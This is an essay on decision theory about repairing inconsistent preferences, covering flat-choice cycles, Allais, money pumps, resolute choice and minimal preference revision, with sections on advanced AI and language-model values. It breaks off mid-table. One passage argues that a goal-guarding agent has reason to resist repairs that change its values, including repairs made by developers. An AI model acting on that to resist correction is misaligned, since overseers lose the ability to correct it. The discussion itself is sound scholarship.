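# Making inconsistent preferences consistent: clarifying an agent's values or changing them

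## What are inconsistent preferences, and what is a repair?

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between options, and a preference is a disposition to rank one option above another. An agent's preferences are inconsistent when no single ranking fits them all. In the 1920s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out that a person with badly ordered preferences would buy bets that lose money however things turn out. Philosophers and economists have argued ever since about whether agents ought to get rid of such inconsistencies. Doing so may give an agent a clearer view of the goals it already had, meaning the things it wants for their own sake, or it may change those goals.

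Take an agent choosing between three flats.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Floor area | Journey to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €900 | 55 m² | 30 minutes |
| B | €1,000 | 60 m² | 25 minutes |
| C | €950 | 50 m² | 20 minutes |

The agent ignores a difference of €50, 5 m² or 5 minutes, but cares about a difference twice that size. So it prefers A to B because A is cheaper, B to C because B is larger, and C to A because C is nearer to work. Each preference is sensible on its own, but together they form a preference cycle. No ranking of the flats can match all three preferences, because whichever flat is at the top, the agent prefers another one to it. Numerical values can't represent the preferences either. If u(A) is the value of flat A, the preferences require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), so u(A) would have to be greater than itself.

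The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives an older example with the same structure, in which three boxes of Christmas ornaments differ noticeably in one colour of ball at a time. The agent's preferences can remain cyclic even if the agent stops ignoring small differences. If the agent now prefers whichever flat wins on more features, B beats A on area and journey, C beats B on rent and journey, and A beats C on rent and area, which is the original cycle in reverse.

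### The consistency requirements

The flat-hunter's preferences violate transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C as well. A second requirement, completeness, is that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the standard result that, for a finite set of options, numbers can represent an agent's preferences, and so rank the options, if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive.

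An agent's preferences are incomplete when they have a gap, which is a pair of options where the agent neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security and no political freedom. If this person were indifferent, a slightly higher salary abroad would make them prefer to emigrate, but because they have a gap, it may not. Many decision theorists don't consider this irrational, because they think rationality constrains the judgments an agent has but doesn't require it to have one about everything. Unlike a cycle, a gap can be removed without giving up any existing preference.

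Independence requires that, in choices involving risk, mixing the same third outcome into both options at the same probability does not reverse the agent's preference. Suppose the agent prefers living in A to living in B, and a coin toss will decide where it lives. One lottery gives A on heads and C on tails, and the other gives B on heads and C on tails. Both give C on tails, so the agent should prefer the first lottery because it gives A on heads.

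People violate this in a well-known problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. A common version uses a hundred numbered tickets, one of which is drawn at random.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 because L2 is a sure thing. They also prefer L3 to L4 because they might get nothing either way and L3 has the bigger prize. But L1 differs from L3 only in the last column, and so does L2 from L4. Once the 66 shared tickets cancel out, the first preference requires 0.34u($2,400) to exceed 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0), and the second requires the opposite, so no assignment of values to the prizes can satisfy both.

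In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that combines these requirements with a fourth axiom, continuity, which requires that when an option lies between a better and a worse one, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as the option itself. If an agent's preferences over lotteries meet all four axioms, it behaves as if it had assigned a number to every outcome and always preferred the lottery with the highest average, weighted by probability. Conversely, any agent whose preferences fit this description meets the axioms. The numbers, which are derived from the agent's preferences, are its utility function, and the average is the expected utility. For example, suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If they would be just as happy with Bangkok as with a lottery that gives a three-in-four chance of Cardiff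 and otherwise Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

The theorem does not show that agents ought to meet the axioms, or that sufficiently capable ones will. Either claim needs a separate argument, such as the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with less than it could have kept for free. The utility function only summarizes the agent's preferences and does not explain why the agent has them.

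None of the four axioms deals with consistency over time, the requirement that a plan that looks best now should still look best when the time comes to carry it out, unless the agent has learned something in between. Suppose a person prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefers two apples in 51 days to one in 50. If their attitude to waiting stays the same, then on day 50 they will prefer the single apple. Economists' standard model, which reduces a good's value by a fixed percentage for each day of delay, rules out this pattern, because delaying both options by 50 days reduces both values by the same proportion. The pattern is possible if the discount rate falls as the delay grows. For example, if the person divides an apple's value by one plus twice the delay in days, one apple now beats two tomorrow by 1 to 0.67, and two apples on day 51 beat one on day 50 by roughly 0.019 to 0.010.

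### Choices, preferences and goals

An observer who suspects an agent of inconsistency usually has only its choices as evidence. A choice is an event, such as signing the lease on flat C. A preference is the disposition behind the choice, and the choice may express it well or badly. Preferences, in turn, are supposed to serve the agent's goals. The flat-hunter's goals might be to have money left over for travel, room for guests and evenings at home.

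In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed doing without the inner levels and defining preference by choice. An agent always ends up choosing something, so its preferences are then complete by definition, which is convenient but hides any gaps in them. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgment that explains choices, partly because people have preferences about things they can't choose, such as which lottery prize they win. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes a related criticism of AI developers who infer people's values from observed behaviour and then treat the resulting preferences as static.

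Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a decision as three steps. A person evaluates the options on each value separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as possible, then decides. In the flat example, the evaluations are consistent (€900 is less than €950, which is less than €1,000), and the cycle arises only in the weighing.

Suppose the agent chooses B over C and A over B, but then chooses C over A. The last choice could come from any of the levels. It might be a mistake, such as ticking the wrong box or reading the wrong bus timetable. If someone points out the mistake, the agent reverses the choice without changing its goals.

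Preferences can also be inconsistent without any carelessness, because the agent's goals really do conflict. The agent wants low rent, space and a short commute, but has no settled rate at which it would give up one for another. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause showed in 1986 that no rule for combining several orderly rankings into one can meet four plausible conditions and also guarantee a complete and transitive result. An agent can therefore rank flats consistently by rent, by space and by commute, and still prefer flat A to B, B to C, and C to A overall.

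The remaining possibility is that the observer described the options too coarsely. Erna, a dinner guest in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, declines the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were an orange as well. Her choices are consistent if she is being polite, because taking the last piece of fruit is then a different option from taking one of two pieces. Likewise, the flat-hunter may have compared B with C while working from home, and C with A after being called back to the office. The cycle disappears once C with a daily commute and C without one are listed as separate options. The philosopher John Broome defends transitivity along these lines. He argues that if the context changes what the agent is getting, the description of the option should include it, and if it doesn't, it should make no difference to the agent's preference.

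This move can remove every cycle, including the ones that ought to worry the agent, because we can always count "C when A is the alternative" as a different thing from "C when B is the alternative". Similarly, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) points out that any history of behaviour fits some utility function, namely one that rates exactly that history above all others. Redescription therefore needs a limit, and the obvious candidate is that a finer description is legitimate only when it picks out something the agent cares about. Erna's case meets this test because she cares about manners, but it is hard to believe that anyone cares, for its own sake, about which flat they turned down.

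### Agents that learn

So far the flat-hunter's preferences have not changed. Experience, training or reflection forms a learning agent's preferences and keeps changing them, so an inconsistency can appear and disappear without anyone deciding that it should.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone ranks three brands of mustard A, B, C, then grows tired of A and comes to like C better. Added to the old preferences, the new preference for C over A creates the same cycle as the flat-hunter's. Some old preference has to change, but the new one doesn't determine which, since the rankings C, A, B and C, B, A both fit it. Logicians have written rules for such updates. The rules in *Preference Change*, by Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, restore consistency while changing as little as possible. A person who tires of a mustard doesn't apply a rule, but just finds one day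 that their ranking is different.

Training does something similar to language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. They built training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. On questions covered in training, models that answered directly came out more one-sided than their training data. A set split 70 to 30 would typically yield a model that sided with the larger group more than 70 per cent of the time. Models that reasoned before answering stayed close to the original proportions. This is a conflict between two groups' opinions, not a cycle within one ranking, but the training method determined how one-sided the outcome was without anyone choosing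 it.

Two models can also have the same preferences but differ in how easily those preferences are reversed. Liu and colleagues trained models first towards Republican answers and then towards Democratic ones. In some of them, scaling back the last round of training flipped 59 per cent of the Democratic answers. It flipped 1 per cent in models where both rounds had produced a Democratic lean.

It also matters when in training a model acquires its values. For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on contested topics at many points during training. The first stage, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, quickly set most of its stances. In one small model, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it within the first tenth of that stage. Later training on pairs of better and worse responses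 moved the stances little, mainly because the two responses in a standard pair tend to take the same side. Pairs built to differ in stance did move them. Bhatia and colleagues measure a value by the average stance of a model's answers, which is evidence at the level of choices. Concluding that anything like a goal moved too would take a further inference.

### Repair, clarification and change of values

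A repair is any change to a set of preferences that makes it satisfy the consistency requirements in question. For the flats, reversing any one of the three preferences is enough. Reversing C over A gives the ranking A, B, C; reversing A over B gives B, C, A; and reversing B over C gives C, A, B. Becoming indifferent between all three would also work. As far as consistency goes, these repairs are equally good.

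Repairs may differ a great deal in what they do to the agent. A clarification is a repair that brings out what the agent already valued. A change of values is a repair after which the agent values something it did not value before, or no longer values something it did. You cannot tell from the final ranking which has happened. Suppose the agent ends up ranking the flats C, A, B. It may have thought about its week and realised that it only ever wanted floor space for guests, who come twice a year, whereas it wants its evenings every day. Or a few months among ambitious colleagues may have left it indifferent to guests and keen to live near the office for its own sake. The ranking is the same in both cases, but in the second the agent has lost one of its old goals.

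The closest distinction to this one in the existing literature is between preference changes that come from new beliefs and those that come from new basic evaluations. A person who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities may stop preferring fluoride toothpaste while still wanting healthy teeth as much as ever. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that changes in information, prices and income could account for addiction, fashion and much else that looks like a change of taste. If this explained every such case, changes of value would hardly exist. Cadilhac and colleagues hold instead that preferences can change without any specifiable or measurable change in belief, and also when an unforeseen possibility comes to light. The second kind of case is hard to classify as either clarifying or changing values, because an agent that has never thought about a possibility may have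 no prior view of it to clarify or change.

Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, conjectures that agents which become more consistent will mostly end up much as they were, only less conflicted. In her example, a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. That comparison seems right, but the creature only has to pick a number within a range it already found acceptable. The flat-hunter has to give up a preference it holds for a reason, and "much as it was" could describe any of the three rankings.

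The difference between clarifying preferences and changing them matters most to an agent that guards its goals. Ulysses wants to hear the sirens and then sail home to Ithaca, but he foresees that their song will make him want to stay, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. He judges this change by his current preferences, and so considers it a disaster even if he would later be content on the island. An agent that reasons this way has reason to welcome a clarification, which helps it get what it already wants, and to resist a repair that would make its future self pursue something else.

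## Does an agent lose anything by staying inconsistent?

An agent that fears for its goals could refuse to fix any inconsistency in its preferences. The standard argument against this is the money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the first published example, from 1955, in which a professor repeatedly cycles through the same three job contracts, paying the dean for each change.

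The same can be done to the flat-hunter. Suppose it lives in A, and a landlord who owns all three flats charges €20 per swap. It prefers C to A because C is nearer to work, so it pays €20 and moves to C. It prefers B to C because B is larger, so it pays €20 and moves to B. It prefers A to B because A is cheaper, so it pays €20 and moves back to A. It is now €60 poorer and back where it started, and the landlord can repeat the cycle. This works only if the fee is small enough that the agent still prefers each new flat after paying it. Even then, the agent has lost something it cares about only if it minds paying for nothing.

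This pump only works on an agent that treats each offer as if it were the last. An agent that knows all three offers are coming can use backward induction, which means predicting its later choices and planning around them. It can predict that once in B, it would pay to go back to A, so moving from C to B would leave it in A with €60 gone. It would rather stay in C with €20 gone. It therefore makes an ordinary purchase, paying €20 to swap A for a flat it likes better, and stops there.

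Rabinowicz recalls in *Money Pump with Foresight* that philosophers widely came to accept that foresight protects agents from money pumps. He had argued for this himself until 1997, when he found a pump that works on agents with foresight, provided the exploiter is persistent. He and Gustafsson later published a simpler one in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), and Gustafsson's book relies on it. In the version about flats, the agent lives in A and the landlord announces up to three offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the series. The table is easiest to read from the bottom up.

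| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It keeps A and pays €20 | It will take B at offer 2 | Accepts, because it prefers A less €20 to B |
| 2 | It moves to B for free | It will take C at offer 3 | Accepts, because it prefers B to C |
| 3 | It moves to C for free | It keeps A for free | Accepts, because it prefers C to A |

So the agent pays €20 at the start to keep a flat it could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers. The landlord hasn't deceived the agent and knows nothing the agent doesn't. If adding a penny to every option wouldn't change the agent's preferences, a longer series of offers can make it pay any amount. Gustafsson gives one that costs the agent over a million dollars.

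### What the argument assumes

Backward induction is controversial because it often requires an agent to predict what it would do after making an irrational choice, when it would have little reason to trust its next decision. The three-offer pump avoids this problem because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series of offers.

Gustafsson proves the result by contradiction. Suppose the agent could refuse offers 1 and 2 without being irrational. It would then still be rational at offer 3, and would expect to be, so it would take C. Refusing offer 2 would therefore amount to choosing C over B, which is irrational given its preferences. So if the agent can rationally reach offer 2, it will take B there. Refusing offer 1 then amounts to choosing B over A less €20, which is also irrational. The agent needs to expect itself to choose rationally only at points it can reach without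 making a mistake.

The argument also needs these assumptions:

- Past choices do not bind. What it is rational to do at any point depends only on the options still open, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.
- If an agent prefers one option to another, there is some small loss it would accept to get the one it prefers.
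- The agent can't escape by treating "A, when I could have had it for free" as a different flat from A.
- If a set of preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, the set is irrational in every situation.

Given the last assumption, it doesn't matter whether the flat-hunter ever meets such a landlord, and the argument isn't really about losing money. Gustafsson says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences have bad effects or that money pumps are common.

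### Ways to keep the cycle and the money

The simplest defence is to refuse the first offer. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has defended a rule called self-regulation, under which an agent avoids any path that may lead to an outcome it would not pick from the full list of outcomes. The flat-hunter would never pick A less €20 from a list that also contains A for free, so it refuses offer 1. It then takes B at offer 2. The landlord earns nothing, but the agent prefers A less €20, the outcome of being exploited, to B.

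Gustafsson objects that the proof above still applies to this agent. Ahmed answers that the agent avoids exploitation, which Gustafsson dismisses as irrelevant to whether the cycle is rational. But it is relevant to whether the agent loses money, and on that question Gustafsson has a better reply. He constructs another pump, with two chance events, in which the agent can secure only two prospects at the start and would pick neither from the full list. The rule can't forbid both, so it gives no guidance and the agent pays.

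The more popular defence is resolute choice, which the philosopher Ned McClennen developed. The agent plans at the outset to refuse all three offers and sticks to the plan. It keeps A and its €20, but it has to turn down C at offer 3, even though it strictly prefers C to A and there is no fee or further offer at that point.

A resolute agent can defend keeping to its plan on the grounds that the plan secures A for free, which is better than the A less €20 it would have got without a plan. Gustafsson replies that this comparison is out of date by offer 3, because the alternative to A is now C. The two sides disagree about whether a judgment of the whole series, made at the start, has any authority over a choice made at the end. The money pump works only on the assumption that past choices do not bind, so it can't establish that assumption.

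Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental rationality without separability*, argues that an agent that does badly by its own lights in a series of risky choices needn't follow expected utility theory for that reason, once we ask whether its attitudes to risky prospects are part of its ends or only a means to them. As Gustafsson reports a later version of her argument, backward induction measures success by the options still open, while the complaint that the agent did badly measures it by the options open at the start. Gustafsson answers that an agent with consistent preferences can satisfy both standards, so an agent that is forced to fail one of them is irrational. This reply is good if both standards are binding, but a defender of resolute choice will deny that they are.

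In gentler versions of resolute choice, the agent doesn't act against its preferences. It might change them when it adopts the plan, so that it no longer wants C at offer 3, but then it has given up the cycle and the money-pump argument has succeeded. It might make itself unable to accept the later offers, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast. Gustafsson objects that the original problem didn't include this option, and that it might cost more than the landlord's fee. Or the agent might come to care about keeping its plans. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because merely having made a plan is no reason to stick to it. Whether or not he is right, an agent that used to want only money, space and free evenings would now also want to keep its plans for their own sake, so it would have changed its values in order to keep its inconsistent preferences.

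### Does the agent have to change its values?

Reversing any one of the three preferences stops the three-offer pump. If the agent comes to prefer A to C, it refuses every offer and keeps A. If it comes to prefer B to A, it refuses to pay and then moves to B. If it comes to prefer C to B, it waits for offer 3 and moves to C. The agent pays nothing in all three cases but ends up in a different flat in each, so the money pump doesn't help it decide which preference to give up.

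An agent can also leave its preferences alone and change how it acts, as the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou proposes. Thoma (2024) explains in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them* that Andreou thinks disorderly preferences can be rational, and gives up the idea that rational agents always act on their preferences. In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same ways of avoiding exploitation, arguing that they don't resolve the irrationality that exposed the agent to it. On either view, an agent can avoid exploitation without having consistent preferences.

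Rabinowicz accepts that foresight doesn't protect agents with cyclic preferences, but he doubts that this makes the preferences irrational. He suggests that rationality in action applies to each choice separately, not to the series. Every choice the flat-hunter makes is correct, given what it expects to do next. Gustafsson agrees that the choices are correct but blames the preferences, because the cycle is why the agent can't count on itself to keep A. I think Gustafsson is right that something is wrong with the set of preferences as a whole, but this doesn't show that the agent has the wrong goals. The flat-hunter could stop preferring C to A just by deciding that its evenings at home are worth less than €50 a month, and it would still want those evenings.

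### Will advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Even if the money pump doesn't settle what an agent ought to do, the threat of exploitation might still make agents more consistent in practice. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) examines an argument of this kind about artificial general intelligence, or AI roughly as capable as humans across cognitive tasks. Bales traces the argument to Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this argument, agents that violate the axioms of expected utility theory are exploitable, but developers will put so much work into making advanced AI competent that it won't be exploitable. It will therefore behave as if it maximises expected utility, which should help us predict what it does.

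Bales rejects every step of the argument. First, nobody has found a money pump that exploits agents that violate continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to remove any risk, however small, of some terrible outcome. This may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss.

Bales also doubts that advanced AI will avoid exploitation altogether, because immunity is worth less than it seems. An exploiter would have to know the AI's preferences, want to take advantage of them and own something to trade. Such an exploiter could probably lie to the AI or threaten it instead, and consistent preferences protect against neither. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles even when every director has a consistent ranking. Bales concedes that events can cause an agent losses without any exploiter. For example, a tenant who reconsiders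 whenever a lease ends could move from A to C to B and back to A, paying for a removal van each time.

There is some evidence that inconsistent beliefs go with poor performance even when nobody exploits them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 language models for the probabilities of various stock returns and calculated the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. In one set of answers, two ranges that didn't overlap got probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but the two combined got 0.8167 instead of 0.7833. The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.002 to 0.2 per unit staked across models, and the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Nobody placed any bets, so the profits only measure incoherence. The result doesn't carry over neatly to preferences, because no future event will show that C was better than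 A in the way that a stock's return can show that a forecast was wrong.

Consistency also has costs, according to Bales. The effort spent on it could go into other abilities, and maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable if the AI distinguishes enough possible states of the world. The cost that matters most here arises when an AI with cyclic preferences helps to train its successor. Suppose the flat-hunter designs a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to move from C to A, and the flat-hunter, which prefers C, will regard this as paying for a worse flat. The same problem comes up whichever preference it removes. (Bales assumes that the agent cares about what happens regardless of which agent it happens to.)

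He is also unsure that greater intelligence makes agents more consistent, since more intelligent agents tend to have more complicated preferences. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured a related property of language models, the share of their error that varies between attempts at the same task. This share grew as the models reasoned and acted for longer, but whether it rose or fell with model size depended on the experiment. But erratic mistakes are not preference cycles, and in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found perfect or nearly perfect transitivity when twelve models chose between investments.

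Bales's last objection is that any behaviour fits some utility function, so even if we know that an AI maximises expected utility, we can't predict anything about what it will do without knowing something about its utility function.

Grace (2021) gave the best reply to this two years earlier, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we should expect the second one to drive off eventually. Likewise, an AI whose behaviour fits some utility function may still have conflicting preferences, which give it a reason to change. Grace thinks the pressure to change can come from the agent itself, its makers or competition with more consistent agents. She expects this pressure to make agents better at pursuing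 goals, because they will waste less effort working against themselves.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans still violate independence in Allais's problem. Bales accepts that the risk of exploitation will probably push AI towards consistency, especially in situations it meets often or where someone is likely to exploit it. Their positions are therefore closer than their papers' titles suggest. Grace leaves open whether an inconsistent agent should want to reform by its own standards, and doubts that there is a well-defined right way for it to do so. But pressure from makers and competitors doesn't depend on the agent wanting to reform. A developer whose AI keeps paying for pointless swaps will want the swaps to stop, and has no particular reason to choose the repair that the AI would mind least.

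## When preferences conflict, which one should give way?

Whether the flat-hunter repairs its own preferences or a developer does, someone has to decide which preference to drop. Transitivity doesn't settle that, because it only rules out the combination of A over B, B over C and C over A. Inconsistent beliefs raise the same difficulty. If someone believes that every shop in town closes on Sundays, that the bakery is a shop and that the bakery opens on Sundays, logic shows only that at least one of these beliefs is false. They can find out which by checking the facts about the bakery, but there may be no comparable facts that show which preference to drop.

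### Wide and narrow scope

Philosophers disagree about whether a requirement of rationality ever demands one particular repair. Way, in *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements*, sets out the two positions. Take a smoker who believes they ought to quit but doesn't intend to. Most philosophers agree that something has gone wrong, but they can state the broken requirement in two ways:

- Narrow scope: if you believe you ought to do something, then rationality requires you to intend to do it.
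- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if you believe you ought to do something, you intend to do it.

On the narrow reading, the smoker must form the intention to quit, while the wide reading only rules out having the belief without the intention. Worsnip (2015) explains in *Narrow-scoping for wide-scopers* that you can satisfy a wide-scope requirement by making either the "if" part false or the "then" part true, so the smoker could also drop the belief.

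John Broome is the most influential defender of wide scope. The main argument for it is that the attitude in the "if" part may itself be irrational. Suppose wishful thinking has convinced someone that they ought to bet their savings on a horse. The narrow reading implies that rationality requires them to intend to bet, which is hard to accept.

Mark Schroeder objects that the wide reading treats two very different smokers the same way: one who follows their conscience and decides to quit, and one who stops believing they ought to quit because they aren't going to. Niko Kolodny's objection is about how people get from one state of mind to the next. If lightning knocked out one of your two inconsistent beliefs, you would become consistent without having changed your mind rationally. Kolodny argues that a requirement can allow two ways out of a conflict only if you could reason your way out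 by either. The smoker can reason from believing they ought to quit to intending to quit, but nobody can reason from merely lacking an intention to dropping a belief.

Way keeps the wide reading and adds separate principles about what counts as good grounds for changing your mind. If a smoker knows that they ought to quit, no good reasoning leads them to drop that belief, but it is still irrational for them to hold it without intending to quit. This seems the better view. It means that the consistency requirement only identifies the conflict, and we need something else to decide how to resolve it.

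The narrow reading wouldn't help the flat-hunter anyway. On that reading, if you prefer A to B and B to C, rationality requires you to prefer A to C. The flat-hunter prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so any two of its preferences require it to reverse the third. If it reversed all three at once, it would end up with the same cycle in the opposite direction. If it reverses one, the other two requirements no longer apply, because both depended on the preference it has just given up. Nothing in the narrow reading determines which one to reverse.

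The smoker has two different kinds of attitude, a belief about what they ought to do and an intention, and it makes sense for the belief to guide the intention. But the flat-hunter's three attitudes are all of the same kind, and none has authority over the others. According to Fink's *The Property of Rationality*, Broome himself holds that whether someone is fully rational doesn't depend on which reading we adopt.

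### Changing as little as possible

A natural answer is that the agent should keep as many of its preferences as it can. Logicians developed a theory of this kind for beliefs in the 1980s, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson adapted it to preferences in the 1990s. Alechina, Liu and Logan, in *Efficient minimal preference change*, summarise the four operations in his model. In a revision, the agent acquires a preference. In a contraction, it gives one up without acquiring the opposite one. An addition introduces a new option, and a subtraction removes one. A subtraction can end a cycle by luck. If someone else rents flat C, the flat-hunter only has to choose between A and B, and it prefers A. If C stays available, it needs a revision or a contraction.

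Alechina and colleagues give the example of Alice, who prefers apples to pears, pears to oranges and oranges to bananas. She learns that bananas are far healthier than apples and comes to prefer them to apples. She can't simply delete her old preference for apples over bananas, because it follows from her other preferences. She prefers apples to oranges and oranges to bananas, and the same goes for pears. She has to break both chains, and there are two equally small ways to do it:

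- She can stop preferring oranges and pears to bananas. Once she adds the new preference, bananas go to the top of her list.
- She can stop preferring apples to oranges and pears. Once she adds the new preference, apples go to the bottom.

Either way, Alice loses three preferences, including the one for apples over bananas, and no smaller change would work. In general, an agent that wants to drop a strict preference loses that preference and one more for every option ranked in between. Alechina and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a smallest change in time proportional to the number of options. It always picks the first kind of solution, though they point out that the other kind is just as small. The two solutions leave Alice with very different tastes, and counting lost preferences can't show which one fits her reason for changing. Bananas should go up if she learned that they are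 healthier than she thought, and apples should go down if she learned that they are less healthy than she thought.

It also matters whether the agent drops preferences one at a time or together. Suppose it prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and therefore X to Z, and wants to stop preferring X to either of the others. If it drops both preferences together, it still prefers Y to Z. If it drops X over Z first, it must also give up either X over Y or Y over Z, because those two together imply X over Z. If it gives up Y over Z, it still has to drop X over Y, which leaves it with no preferences. Looking ahead avoids this, but Alechina and colleagues prove that finding the smallest change for a whole set of preferences is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case.

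In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff (2011) argues for keeping changes small because preferences take effort to change, especially those that come from appetites or addictions. A preference may also preserve the result of reasoning that the agent has since forgotten. And people couldn't make long-term plans if they kept changing what they wanted for no reason.

Grüne-Yanoff uses the principle to compare Hansson's model with a Bayesian one by Richard Bradley. The test case is a diner who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. After trying both menus, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. If she keeps the new preference, she can adopt any of three rankings.

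| New ranking | Pairs reversed | Restaurants with a new value | Total shift in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |

Hansson's model compares rankings by the pairs on which they differ, so it excludes the last ranking and leaves a tie between the other two.

Bradley's model represents the diner's state of mind by a probability p and a desirability v for every proposition. Suppose she revises the desirability of some mutually exclusive possibilities A₁, A₂ and so on, while her beliefs stay the same. The new desirability v* of any other prospect X is then

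v*(X) = v(X) + Σ [v*(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] · p(Aᵢ | X).

Under this formula, X gains or loses value in proportion to how likely it is to lead to the things she has changed her mind about. If the Chinese restaurant becomes more desirable by 3 and an evening in the old town has a one-in-three chance of ending there, the evening becomes more desirable by 1. This describes well how a change of taste spreads. But if X is one of the restaurants themselves, the formula only equates its new desirability with itself, so the model allows all three rankings.

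Grüne-Yanoff tries to help by adding a measure of distance to Bradley's model. One candidate counts how many restaurants get a new value, and gives the same result as Hansson's. Another adds up how far the values move, and by that measure all three rankings are equally far from the original. With a fourth restaurant at the bottom of the list, the measures all give different results. Moving the Afghan restaurant to last place changes only one value but reverses three pairs. Swapping the Afghan and Chinese restaurants changes two values and reverses three pairs, but ties for the smallest total shift.

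Grüne-Yanoff thinks that counting pairs is the most intuitive measure, because overturning each judgment takes effort, but this isn't obvious. If the diner got food poisoning at the Afghan restaurant, she should move it to the bottom and keep the rest of her ranking the same, however many pairs this reverses. Grüne-Yanoff can allow for such cases, because the principle protects a preference only when the agent has no better reason to give it up. For instance, if the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have Pakistani chefs and cook similarly, whatever put the diner off one may be a reason to think less of the other. She should then adopt the ranking that reverses all three pairs. Hansson's model can't easily account for such reasons, as Grüne-Yanoff admits. Counting reversals is therefore mostly useful to an agent that doesn't know why its preferences have changed.

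The number of preferences an agent must change also depends on which ones it started with. In a variation on another of Grüne-Yanoff's cases, two diners prefer both Afghan and Chinese food to Bangladeshi, but only one of them also prefers Afghan to Chinese. Both then come to prefer Bangladeshi to Afghan. The diner with no view about Afghan and Chinese food only has to reverse that one preference, but the other now has a cycle and must give up another preference too.

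### Preferences over preferences

An agent may be unable to leave options tied. In an example from Haret and Wallner's *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, a streaming service has to display three films in order, based on its estimate of a user's preferences. When the user reports liking the third film better than the first, the service is in the same position as the diner, and it has to choose a place in the order for the second film.

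Storing only what the tied rankings have in common doesn't help. The only preference the diner's two rankings share is Chinese over Afghan. Storing that alone would also allow the ranking Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan, which minimal change had excluded. Haret and Wallner prove that this problem arises for every measure of distance that meets four mild conditions, such as not depending on what the options are called.

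Their solution develops the economist Amartya Sen's suggestion that people settle conflicts between their preferences by having preferences over those preferences. The agent orders the comparisons between adjacent options in its old ranking by how reluctant it is to give them up. It starts with the new preference and everything that doesn't conflict with it. Then it restores the old comparisons one at a time, from most to least firmly held, skipping any that would create a cycle. Suppose the diner is surer that Afghan beats Bangladeshi than that Bangladeshi beats Chinese. She starts with Chinese over Afghan and restores Afghan over Bangladeshi. Restoring Bangladeshi over Chinese would create a cycle, so she skips it and ends up ranking Chinese first, Afghan second and Bangladeshi third.

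Haret and Wallner also prove a converse, that any method that always produces a single ranking and meets four conditions works as if it followed such an order of firmness. One condition is that the method must build the new ranking from the new preference and parts of the old ranking, without any unrelated changes. So an agent that settles these conflicts by such a method has to treat some preferences as more important than others.

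Like a utility function, though, this order only summarises what the agent does. A diner who goes through her old comparisons in alphabetical order would also meet all the conditions. She would keep her preference for Afghan food over Bangladeshi because A comes before B, which wouldn't be evidence that she cares more about that preference.

### Keeping the strongest preferences

The strength of the preferences would be a better basis for such an order. Suppose the flat-hunter prefers A to B with strength 4, B to C with strength 2 and C to A with strength 1. There are six ways to rank the flats.

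| Ranking | Preferences reversed | Number | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
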